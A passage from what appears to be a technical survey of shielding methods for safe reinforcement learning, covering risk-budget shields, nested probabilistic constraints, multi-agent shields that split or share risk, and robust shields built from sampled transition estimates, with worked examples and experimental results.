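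A shield's design therefore has to include an assumption about the runs it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, based on the assumption that the agent would have been as careful as possible in those runs. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it permits the reckless action in both rooms. Their pessimistic shield is based on the worst case for those runs. It is always safe, but in the example it blocks the reckless action in both rooms.

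A better solution is to divide the permitted risk in advance. For example, the shield could allow the reckless action with probability up to 0.7 in the left room and 0.3 in the right room, for a total risk of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield "saturated" if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. They prove that such a shield always exists and approximate one using the agent's recorded choices. Their program adds a recorded choice to the permitted ones if the shield remains safe.

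In a drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 0.2, an agent trained only for reward had a risk of 0.24, and the additive shield did not reduce it. The shield built from recorded choices reduced the risk to 0.20 and allowed 66% of the agent's choices. A shield that permits only the safest actions allowed 21%.

The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must wait until an episode ends before putting new permissions into effect. If it added them at once, it would permit the reckless action in the left room during a run that reached that room, and in the right room during a run that reached that one, because being reckless in only one of the rooms is safe. Each of the two shields would be safe by itself, but the agent would be reckless whichever room it reached, which is unsafe.

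### Carrying a risk budget

A shield can keep track of past risks if the state includes how much risk the agent may still take. Goodall and colleagues describe several ways to manage this risk budget.

The simplest way to divide the risk limit across steps is a fixed schedule. The designer chooses budgets ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on that add up to at most the overall limit, and the shield allows an action at step t only if Q(s, a) ≤ εₜ. By the union bound, the total risk stays within the limit. However, an agent that reaches its first doorway at step 500 can no longer use the budgets of the earlier steps.

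An adaptive budget carries unused risk forward. It starts at the overall limit, and the shield allows an action only if Q(s, a) is no higher than the current budget bₜ. After the action, the new budget is

bₜ₊₁ = V(sₜ₊₁) + bₜ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

In the detour example, the budget starts at 0.2. The first detour has Q = 0.19, so the shield allows it. If the agent gets through, its new budget is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.19 = 0.11. The second detour also has Q = 0.19, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.19.

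The adaptive rule adds the same unused amount to the budget of every possible next state, even if risks pay off much better in some states than in others. Goodall and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP that leads to a left branch with probability 0.1 and to a right branch with probability 0.9. In each branch, the agent has two actions, one cautious and one certain to end in an unsafe state. The limit is 0.5, and the rewards are:

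| Branch | Probability | Cautious action | Reckless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the agent is reckless with probability x on the left and y on the right, the limit requires 0.1x + 0.9y ≤ 0.5. Recklessness adds 999 to the reward on the right and only 2 on the left, so the agent should be reckless only on the right, with x = 0 and y = 5/9. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × (5/9 × 1,000 + 4/9 × 1) = 500.4. If the limit of 0.5 applied to each branch separately, its expected reward would be at most 450.55.

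The agent has to randomise to achieve this. Always choosing the reckless action on the right would have a risk of 0.9, so a deterministic agent can be reckless only on the left, which earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.

If the reckless action on the right earned 1 instead of 1,000, the best policy would be to act recklessly on the left and cautiously on the right. The best division of the budget depends on the rewards, which the agent is still learning, so the most flexible scheme lets the agent choose the division.

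### The probabilistic shield of 2025

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues turned this idea into a shield with a proof of safety. Its states are pairs (s, b), where s is a state of the original MDP and b is the remaining budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of two actions, and a budget α(s′) for every state s′ that may come next. The shield imposes two conditions, shown here for a single action:

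Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ b

α(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every s′

The upper condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than its budget allows. If the agent mixes actions, this condition applies to the average over the mixture. The lower condition prevents the agent from entering a state with a budget that no policy could keep to. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, because V is 1 there.

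To sketch the safety proof, let p be the overall limit, which is also the initial budget, and suppose the budget is fixed at 1 once the agent reaches an unsafe state. The average budget never rises from one step to the next, so the expected budget after n steps is at most p. The expected budget is also at least the probability that the agent has reached an unsafe state by then, because each run in which it has done so contributes a budget of 1. That probability is therefore at most p for every n, and so is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

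This argument does not depend on what the agent has learned, so the guarantee covers training as well as later use. It also removes the danger of switching between policies. Suppose agent 1, with a limit of 0.15, makes a hidden return trip to RoomA and an update then makes it head for RoomB. If it passes on as much budget as it can, its budget develops as follows:

| Proposed step | Risk of the step | Budget before | Budget after |
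|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden crossing to RoomA | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.0957 |
| Hidden crossing back to HallA | 0.06 | 0.0957 | 0.0380 |
| Hidden crossing to RoomB | 0.05 | 0.0380 | not allowed with certainty |

After the first crossing, for example, the budget x must satisfy 0.06 × 1 + 0.94x = 0.15. The shield can still allow RoomB some of the time. A hidden return trip there has a risk of 0.0975, so the agent may make it with probability 0.0380 / 0.0975 = 0.39. The total risk is then exactly 0.15, compared with 0.20 without a budget.

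In practice, the shield uses an approximation of V, which must not underestimate the risk. If it did, the agent could reach a state where its budget is too small for any available action. Ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors, approaches V from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use versions that also compute an upper bound. Every state must also have an action whose successors have an average bound no higher than the state's own, so that the agent always has a permitted choice.

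If V is exact, the shield also preserves optimality: the best policy in the enlarged MDP achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original, even among policies that use memory and randomness. If V is approximated, the reward gets closer to that level as the bound tightens. The agent can use any standard learning algorithm, and the method avoids linear programming, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider too slow for large problems.

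The method requires known safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that affect whether the agent reaches an unsafe state, but the agent can learn the rewards during training. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the computed risk with a learned estimate, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The 2025 shield with known dynamics handles one agent and one limit on reaching an unsafe state, such as P≤0.15(◇ captured₁).

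### SC2 and nested formulas

A single budget is not enough for a nested formula such as P≥0.9(□ P≥0.6(□ ¬captured₁)), because the agent must track both bounds. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the budget to all formulas of CPCTL, the fragment for safety properties with nested bounds.

They attach a profile to every state. It contains a truth value for each state formula that occurs in the specification, and a probability for each path formula. In this example, two numbers determine the rest of the profile. Let x be the probability that agent 1 is never captured, and y the probability that the inner bound always holds. They follow these rules:

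- x is 0 in a captured state. Elsewhere it is the average of x over the next states.
- y is 0 if x is below 0.6. Otherwise it is the average of y over the next states.

The table gives the profiles of the two routes that showed how the nested formula differs from a plain limit. Route A has a risk of 0.1, and route B has a 0.2 chance of entering a state where the risk is 0.5.

| State | x | Inner bound | y | Whole formula |
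|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of route A | 0.9 | true | 0.9 | true |
| Start of route B | 0.9 | true | 0.8 | false |
| Route B, after straying | 0.5 | false | 0 | false |

When there is a choice of actions, one policy may achieve a higher x and another a higher y, so the algorithm uses value iteration to compute a set of achievable profiles for each state. The set must be inductive, meaning that for every profile in it, some distribution over actions delivers that profile using only profiles from the sets of the next states. (*SC2* reverses this inclusion in its definition. As printed, the definition would admit the set of all profiles, including impossible ones such as a captured state with x = 1. The later lemmas require the direction given here.) The largest inductive set contains exactly the profiles that some policy can achieve.

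The algorithm then builds an augmented MDP in which each state consists of an original state and a profile. Each action has two parts, a distribution over the original actions and a promised profile for each possible outcome. The shield accepts an action only if every promised profile belongs to the set for its state and the promised profiles together satisfy the current profile.

The shield therefore forbids distributions over actions rather than individual actions. Suppose agent 1 can choose between routes A and B and the outer bound is 0.85 instead of 0.9. Taking route B with probability t gives y = 0.9 − 0.1t, so the shield allows the agent to take it up to half the time. With the original bound of 0.9, the shield forbids route B entirely.

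Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every deterministic, memoryless policy in the augmented MDP corresponds to a policy of the original MDP that satisfies the formula. They also prove that if the algorithm uses the largest inductive set, the best of these policies earns as much reward as any safe policy of the original MDP. The corresponding policy in the original MDP may be randomised and use memory, since the profile records what the agent needs to know about the past.

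These results apply to deterministic policies, which learning agents do not follow. The implementation uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a neural network outputs a probability distribution and the agent samples its next choice from it. A further theorem shows that such sampling is safe, because all the promises in a profile are lower bounds on probabilities. If every choice the agent might sample keeps a probability at or above its bound, the average over those choices is also at or above the bound. The theorem would not hold in this form for a language that also allowed upper bounds, such as "the chance of staying safe must be below 0.6".

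The network can still output a choice that breaks the rules. When it does, the program mixes that choice with one known to be allowed, using weights t and 1 − t such that the mixture is allowed. The program then samples an ordinary action from the mixture, carries it out in the original environment and attaches the promised profile to the next state.

The safety guarantee holds regardless of how well PPO learns, but the learned policy may not be optimal. The theorem concerns the best policy in the augmented MDP, which PPO may fail to find.

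### The SC2 experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested SC2 with the formula P≥q(□ P≥0.6(□ ¬unsafe)) for q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Setting q = 0.9 limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state to 0.1. Setting q = 0.5 limits it to 0.4 rather than 0.5, because the inner bound must already hold in the initial state.

They used four environments:

| Environment | Task | Unsafe states | Seeds |
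|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Keep a buffer of 20 packets from running empty | Fast rate used in more than half of the steps | 3 |
| Colour bomb, 15 × 15 grid | Reach a coloured region although some moves go astray | Cells with bombs | 3 |
| Mini-Pacman, 8 × 10 grid | Collect coins | Contact with the ghost | 3 |
| Pacman, 15 × 19 grid | Collect coins | Contact with the ghost | 5 |

The streaming task shows how the constraint can conflict with the reward. A packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7 per step. A new one arrives with probability 0.9 at the fast rate and 0.1 at the slow rate. To keep the buffer level steady, the controller must use the fast rate in 75% of steps, but its quota is 50%. Over a long episode, a controller that nearly always respects this quota cannot prevent outages.

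The largest environment, Pacman, has more than 100,000 states, even though the program left the coins out of the safety computation. It could omit them because they affect the reward but not the ghost. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer's processor, so the method is practical at this size. The amount of computation also depends on the formula, since each additional path formula adds a dimension to the sets of profiles.

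The results are reward curves for the two values of q. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not report how often the agents reached unsafe states, reasoning that the policy satisfies the constraint by construction. The experiments show that agents can learn under the shield, but they do not test the implementation. A programming error in the shield, or a computed set that is not quite inductive, could cause violations that would not appear in a reward curve.

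SC2 handles a single agent and takes the MDP as input, including its transition probabilities. Its language can express the individual limits of the flag domain if they use ≤ instead of <, so in principle it could shield all three robots if one central controller chose their joint actions. Leaving out the flags, which do not affect captures, would reduce the 820 million states to about 13 million. That is still on the order of a hundred times the size of the Pacman task, and every state has a choice of joint actions. SC2 provides no way to divide a profile among robots that choose their actions separately.

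## Sharing a constraint among agents that act separately

The single-agent shields that come with proofs rely on a model in which only chance affects the outcome of an action. With several agents, the outcome also depends on what the other agents do at the same time.

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a one-lane crossing, and each can go or wait. They collide only if both go. Whether "go" is safe for robot 1 therefore depends on what robot 2 chooses. If a shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots must wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with an example of the same form, in which the best joint action is for one agent to act and the other to hold back.

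A designer could treat the team as one decision-maker that chooses an action for every agent at once, but nine cars with three possible accelerations each have 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions in every state.

### A central shield

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) build a central shield from a coarse model of the environment and a safety formula in linear temporal logic. They treat the problem as a game in which one player picks what the agents observe and the other picks their joint action, and compute the states from which the second player can avoid a violation forever. The shield allows exactly the joint actions that keep the game in these states.

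For two robots in a six-cell corridor, for example, the coarse model records only the distance between them. If they are in neighbouring cells and the right-hand robot tries to move left while the other stays, the shield makes both stay and penalizes the robot whose action it changed. When the shield corrects a joint action, it changes as few agents' actions as possible.

At the one-lane crossing, a central shield blocks only the joint action "both go", so the robots can learn which should go first. But it must receive every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. The Imperial shield is also central in this sense, because it looks up the abstract state of the whole team, and its joint-option rule makes agents wait for each other.

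A large penalty for collisions cannot replace a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for agents using independent Q-learning, some collisions remained, and on two of the four maps the agents stopped reaching their targets.

### Factored shields

Central synthesis failed on these maps with more than two agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also tested factored shields, each of which monitors one block of the map and the agents currently in it. To cross into another block, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield rejects the request, the agent stays where it is.

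They compared both designs on four grid maps with two agents. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes other agents into account only where conflicts arise. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured after 1,000 training episodes:

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
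| Pentagon | 0.20 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. The factored shields were slightly slower than the central one on every map, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute to delays when agents switch shields.

In another test, four agents had to swap or cross positions in an open space. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without a shield collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in the other. Agents with factored shields never collided, though in the second layout they earned less reward.

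Factored shields still need communication at the borders, and they do not guarantee progress. If the border between two shields runs across the middle of the one-lane crossing, the robots can enter from opposite ends and meet at the border, where each shield blocks the robot coming from the other side. The robots don't collide, but neither can get across unless one backs out.

### Local shields without communication

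Melcer and colleagues remove communication by splitting a central shield into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a joint action known to be safe and adds actions to the agents' lists one at a time. It keeps an addition only if every combination of listed actions is still safe and each agent can still tell which state the shield is in.

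At the crossing, the program can start with "both wait" and add "go" for robot 1. It cannot also add "go" for robot 2, because the lists would then allow a collision. Robot 1 therefore always has priority, even in episodes where robot 2 should go first. This loss is unavoidable with independent lists, since no pair of lists allows exactly the three safe combinations.

Agents may also see too little to know which list applies. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, address this with shields that have memory. The designer specifies which sequences of states are safe, and a program turns this specification into a local shield for each agent. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with its agent's observations so far and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Even two blind robots can cross safely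 this way if they know the starting position, because their shields can follow the same schedule.

Sometimes no action is safe in all the situations that remain possible. Yang and Yoshida call this a shield failure and count it separately from collisions. They tested agents that chose at random among the permitted actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, using the more permissive of their two specifications:

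| Agents | How far each can see | Collisions | Shield failures | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0 | 0 | 0.906 |
| 2 | Blind | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |

Without a shield, two random agents collided in 73% of runs and three collided in 97%. The stricter specification never led to a shield failure, but it kept the agents in place so often that two of them reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

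The program also uses PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure, without fixing the agents' policies. Each highest probability is an upper bound that holds whatever the agents learn, as long as they take only permitted actions.

### Shields that rely on assumptions about other agents

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, build each agent's shield separately, without first computing a central one. In their main example, ten cars drive in a line. A random process drives the front car, and nine agents drive the others. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. It must keep that distance above 0 and below 200 metres.

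A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill. Brorholt and colleagues therefore number the cars from back to front and build each shield on the assumption that the cars behind meet their own requirements. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption. It keeps that car from hitting the next one, whose shield can be built on this guarantee, and so on to the front.

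The fixed order prevents circular reasoning. Without it, one could prove that robot 1 may go at the crossing if robot 2 waits, and that robot 2 may go if robot 1 waits. Both proofs are correct, but the robots collide if each acts on its own proof.

Small shields take much less computation to build than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped synthesizing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of distances, one small shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it.

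The agents then learned one after another, each adapting to those already trained. Their goal was to minimize the total distance to the cars in front. The trained agents reached a total of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for agents that acted at random, with both groups shielded. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard deep-learning algorithm for several agents, reached 16,854 without a shield, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash.

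Brorholt and colleagues also tested a chemical plant with ten production units, whose tanks must not overflow or leave consumers without supply. The agents have more than a billion joint actions, but the separate shields took less than a second to compute. Agents trained one after another under these shields had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO without a shield.

In both cases, the designers wrote the assumptions by hand. Adalat and colleagues automate the search for them and allow assumptions that depend on each other. A "contract" in their method consists of one promise per agent, written in linear temporal logic. For the crossing, robot 2 might promise to wait until robot 1 has left the lane. The program handles each contract as follows:

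1. It checks that the promises together imply the safety requirement for the team.
2. It adds to the state a record of whether each promise is still intact.
3. It looks for the largest set of states in which every agent can have a non-empty list of actions, such that all combinations of listed actions keep the promises and stay in the set.
4. If the initial state is in this set, the contract is certified and each agent receives its own list.

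Circular assumptions are harmless here because step 3 checks the agents' lists together. If both robots had "go" on their lists, the combination would fail the check.

The program certifies a collection of contracts before training. During training, it tries them over blocks of episodes and favours those that have recently earned the most reward. For the crossing, it could certify one contract for each crossing order and learn which order is better. Adalat and colleagues prove that every episode is safe, and that the best safe deterministic policy remains available if some contract in the collection permits it. They tested the method in six environments. In three, no shield could meet the requirement while treating the other agents' actions as arbitrary.

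### Dividing a risk budget

The shields described so far are designed for absolute safety, so they guard against every possible violation, however unlikely. In the flag domain, they would keep the robots out of every watched passage. A requirement that allows some risk raises the question of how much of it each agent may take.

Suppose the probability that at least one of two agents fails must be at most 0.1. If each agent keeps its own risk at or below 0.05, the union bound guarantees that the limit is met, however the two failures are related. Any other split that adds up to 0.1 also works.

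An equal split wastes part of the budget when the agents face different risks. In the flag domain, suppose agent 1 stays away from the cameras and agent 2 makes a hidden return trip to RoomB, with a risk of 0.0975. This is within the team's limit of 0.1, but an equal split gives each agent only 0.05. Agent 2 could then make the trip in at most 51% of episodes, while agent 1's share goes unused. A split of 0 and 0.1 would allow the trip every time.

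If both agents can use the risk budget, more of it should go to the agent that gains more per unit of risk. Suppose agent 2 can fetch a flag from RoomB with a risk of 0.0975 per trip, and agent 3 can fetch one from RoomA with a risk of 0.1164. If they split a budget of 0.1 evenly, they can attempt an average of 0.51 + 0.43 = 0.94 trips per episode. If agent 2 instead gets 0.0975, enough for one trip every episode, and agent 3 gets the remaining 0.0025, the average rises to 1.02.

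The union bound also ignores the possibility that both agents fail in the same episode. How much budget this wastes depends on how their failures are related:

| Relation between the failures | Team's risk if each agent's risk is 0.05 | Highest equal risk that would keep the team at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same episode | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Independent | 0.0975 | 0.0513 |
| Always in the same episode | 0.05 | 0.1 |

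The waste is negligible if the agents fail independently, but large if one cause, such as a power cut, makes them all fail together. Ten agents that fail together, each with a failure probability of 0.01, would have a team risk of only 0.01, a tenth of the limit.

The higher limits in the table are safe only if the designer is certain how the agents' failures are related. If the designer gives each agent 0.0513 because the failures seem independent, but they in fact never coincide, the team's risk is 0.1026. Learning can also change the relation, for example if agent 2 learns to enter a passage only when agent 1 has got through.

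Agents that communicate can pass on budget they have not used. If agent 1 decides not to cross, it can give its 0.05 to agent 2. But an agent that takes a risk and survives has still used its budget. If agent 1 crosses with a risk of 0.05, survives and then hands over 0.05, agent 2 has a budget of 0.1, and the team's risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. Once agent 1 has survived, agent 2's correct budget x satisfies 0.05 + 0.95x = 0.1, so x is about 0.0526.

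A fixed split can provide a probability bound for agents that learn separately if each agent can control its own risk. If a camera's chance of detecting a robot depends only on how that robot crosses, each robot can run its own single-agent budget shield with its share as the limit. No robot then needs information about the others' actions, and the bound holds throughout training if the detection probabilities are correct.

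A collision in the one-lane crossing is harder to assign because neither robot controls that risk alone. The designer has to make one robot responsible, such as the one that is supposed to wait, and count any collision against its share of the allowed risk.

### Agents outside the designer's control

A contract does not help if robot 2 belongs to another company and has no shield. A designer can then model the situation as a stochastic game and use an rPATL query to find the lowest risk that the controlled agents can guarantee in the worst case. A model checker computes this risk by taking the minimum over actions in states where a controlled agent moves, the maximum over actions in states where an opponent moves, and the average over chance events.

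Pranger and Könighofer's tool uses turn-based games, so a designer who models simultaneous moves has to choose an order. At the crossing, the outside robot should move second. If it moved first in the model, robot 1 could react to a choice it cannot yet see in reality, and the computed risk would be too low.

Pranger and Könighofer tested such a shield in their grid world with a patrolling adversary. The adversary follows a fixed route, but the model allows it to move as harmfully as possible. Over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The adversary kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training.

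In this experiment, the risk threshold for each action was 0. This makes the guarantee absolute if the agent starts in a state from which it can always escape, because a zero-risk action leads only to states where another zero-risk action is available. With a positive threshold, the total risk over a run can exceed the threshold, as with any limit on single actions.

Worst-case shields can be very cautious. If the outside robot ignores the right of way in 2% of episodes, robot 1 could cross with a risk of 0.02. A worst-case analysis gives the crossing a risk of 1, because the outside robot could always choose to go. But the 2% figure comes from past behaviour, which may change if the outside robot is also learning.

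### Probabilistic logic shields

Instead of blocking risky actions, a probabilistic logic shield makes them less likely. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea from one agent to several. Each shield is a small logic program that estimates how likely each action is to be safe. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing an action by this estimate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

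π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy π. Suppose robot 1 goes with probability 0.8, and going is safe with probability 0.7. Waiting is always safe. The average safety is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, so the shield reduces the probability of going from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.7) / 0.76 ≈ 0.74. The risk of a collision falls from 0.24 to 0.22, which would still exceed a limit of 0.1.

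Chatterji and Acar prove that the shielded policies are at least as safe as the originals, but only as measured by each agent's own shield. Suppose two robots can pass each other safely only if one chooses side A and the other chooses side B. Each robot currently chooses either side with probability 0.5, but each shield uses an old estimate that the other robot chooses A with probability 0.9. Both shields therefore make their robots choose B with probability 0.9. Each shield's estimate of the probability of passing safely rises from 0.50 to 0.82, but the actual probability falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

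Chatterji and Acar use "safe" broadly, for any behaviour the rules encourage. In one experiment, two agents on a grid could harvest plants alone or hunt stags together, with a penalty for hunting alone. The strongest shield, which encouraged hunting together, increased successful hunts per episode from 0.09 to 77. It also doubled penalties, from 5.5 to 11.1, because the agents attempted far more hunts.

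They also trained groups of five in which only some agents had shields. Groups with more shielded agents cooperated more, especially when all agents shared neural networks, because the unshielded agents then also learned from the shielded ones. This is evidence that shields can influence other agents indirectly, but it does not bound what the unshielded agents will do.

### When the other agents keep learning

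A bound survives further learning if its proof covers everything the other agents might do. If it depends on an estimate of their current policies, it can fail after their next update. The methods make different demands on the other agents:

| Method | Guarantee | What the other agents must do |
|---|---|---|
| Central or factored shields | Absolute | Submit every action to a shield |
| Lists split from a central shield | Absolute | Keep to their own lists |
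| Local shields with memory | No collision unless a shield fails; PRISM bounds the probability of failure | Keep to their permitted actions |
| Ordered assumptions or contracts | Absolute | Keep their own shields switched on |
| Split risk budget | Probability bound for the team | Stay within their own shares |
| rPATL shield | Bound on the risk of each action, absolute at threshold 0 | Make only moves that the model includes |
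| Probabilistic logic shield | At least as safe as without it, by its own estimate | Behave as the estimate assumes |

Switching contracts during an episode can be unsafe even when each contract is safe. Suppose robot 1 enters the lane because the current contract requires robot 2 to wait, and the program then switches to the contract that gives robot 2 priority. Robot 2 may now go, and the robots can collide. Adalat and colleagues therefore allow switches only between episodes. All agents must also switch together, so even agents that do not communicate during an episode must agree beforehand on which contract applies.

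None of these methods enforces a nested PCTL formula throughout training while allowing some risk when agents' safety depends on each other's actions. An absolute shield can satisfy P≥0.9(□ P≥0.6(□ ¬captured₁)), but only by making captures impossible. If the agents' risks don't interact, each could use SC2 with its own model and formula. But at the one-lane crossing, robot 1's chance of staying safe changes whenever robot 2 changes its policy. A shield for a nested formula would have to keep the probabilities guaranteed to both robots consistent, even though neither robot knows what the other will do next.

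## Training when the transition probabilities are unknown

A budget shield protects agents from the first episode only because its designer already knows how often each camera detects a robot. Without this information, the direct way to measure a camera's detection rate is to send robots past it and count the captures, which a strict enough shield would prevent.

### Prior knowledge that makes training safer

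No learning method can solve this problem without some prior knowledge. For example, if either of two untested doorways could be deadly, nobody can bound the risk to the first robot that uses one.

Knowing an upper bound on each probability can help keep training safe. The Imperial safe game requires only each camera's highest detection probability, and for a single agent its limit on captures then holds from the first episode. A policy known to be safe, such as braking in a car, also helps, because the agent can switch to it when another action looks too risky. But a robot that always waits in HallB learns nothing about the camera at the door. Robots can get caught in a simulator without harm, although any errors in the simulator carry over to the estimates. Designers can also use logged data from robots that have already taken the risks.

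Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show how the guarantee depends on what the designer knows. Their method trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. The shield executes an action of the first policy only if taking it, and following the backup policy from then on, keeps the risk within the budget for that step. The method has three modes:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee begins |
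|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | At the first step of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated by counting outcomes | After enough visits to every state–action pair, with a stated confidence |
| Model-free | Risk of each action learned directly | Only in the limit, when learning has converged |

In the two learned modes, the agent also has to learn the backup policy. Early in training, both the check and the action that replaces a rejected one are unreliable.

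The number of visits that the model-based guarantee requires grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

Here H is a horizon within which the risk of dangerous actions becomes detectable, ε′ is smaller than the risk budget for one step, and δ sets the confidence. The small budget per step makes this number very large. If a designer splits a limit of 0.15 evenly over 1,000 steps and uses a horizon of 50, the factor (H/ε′)² alone exceeds 10¹¹.

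In experiments on small simulated tasks, RECREG met the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger state spaces. These results cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they do not show how safe the agents were at the start of training.

### How much data one camera takes

Suppose agent 2 wants to go from HallB to RoomB and back in direct view of the camera, with a risk limit of 0.3. The true detection probability is 0.15, so the trip has a risk of 0.2775 and is acceptable. The designer doesn't know this, but has a record of n crossings in which the camera detected the robot 15% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval with a margin of

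√( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

on either side of the observed rate. A cautious designer uses the upper end of this interval for both crossings:

| Recorded crossings | Upper end of the interval | Worst-case risk of the trip | Within the limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.193 | 0.349 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.1636 | 0.3004 | No |
| 20,000 | 0.1596 | 0.294 | Yes |

The trip first passes after about 10,400 crossings. If real robots made these crossings, the camera would detect them about 1,550 times before the designer could approve the trip, even though it was acceptable from the start.

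The observed rate will also rarely be exactly 0.15. With 20,000 crossings, it is low enough for the trip to pass in about 93% of cases. In the other 7% or so, the designer rejects a safe trip by chance.

A tighter confidence interval reduces the number of crossings needed. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a probability of 0.5. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of detections and requires only about 3,000 crossings.

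Using the observed rate without a margin would need far less data, but unsafe trips can pass. If the true detection probability were 0.17, the trip would have a risk of 0.311 and should fail. With the rate observed over 100 crossings, it would still pass about 46% of the time.

### Robust MDPs and robust shields

A robust MDP extends this worst-case reasoning to a whole model. For each state s and action a, it has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state instead of a single one. At every step, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the set and may base the choice on everything that has happened so far. A policy satisfies a requirement only if it does so for all choices of the adversary. If the sets are defined by intervals on the transition probabilities, such as [0.14, 0.16], the model is also called an interval MDP.

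Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the budget shield to such models. As before, the agent chooses an action and a budget α(s′) for every possible next state. The shield now compares the current budget b with the worst case over the set:

max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ μ(s′) · α(s′) ≤ b

Each α(s′) must also be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the risk from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary tries to maximize the risk.

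The camera trip starts with a budget of 0.3. With 10,000 recorded crossings, the agent can have at most (0.3 − 0.1636) / 0.8364 = 0.1631 left after crossing into RoomB. The way back requires 0.1636, so the shield does not allow the whole trip with certainty. With 20,000 recorded crossings, the agent can have 0.167 left, which is more than the 0.1596 then required for the way back.

The shield also allows random mixtures of actions, so the agent can sometimes make the trip even when there is too little data to certify it outright. With data from 1,000 crossings, the agent may make the trip with probability 0.3 / 0.349 = 0.86 and must otherwise stay in HallB. A shield that could only approve or reject the whole trip would forbid it.

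Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, which means that every policy it allows meets the limit for every choice of the adversary. They also prove a form of optimality. For every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, the shield allows one that earns nearly as much. If the total reward is at most B in absolute value, the loss is at most

2B · e / (e + m)

where e is the largest error in the computed bound β and m is the gap between the risk limit and the value of β in the initial state. For a task with a total reward of at most 9, an error of 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. With an exact β, nothing is lost relative to the best policy that is safe in the robust MDP. The remaining loss, relative to the best safe policy of the true MDP, shrinks as more data narrow the sets.

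To build the sets, a program samples each action in each state from a simulator and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition probability. The intervals are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability they all contain the true values. The program uses the union bound to divide an overall error probability of 0.05 among the intervals, so each interval gets only a small share.

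Sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Even if a robot passes a doorway a thousand times undetected, a hidden camera may still have a tiny chance of detecting it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has at least a known minimum probability. For example, if every camera detects at least 5% of the robots that pass it, a 95% interval rules out a camera at a doorway after 72 crossings without a detection.

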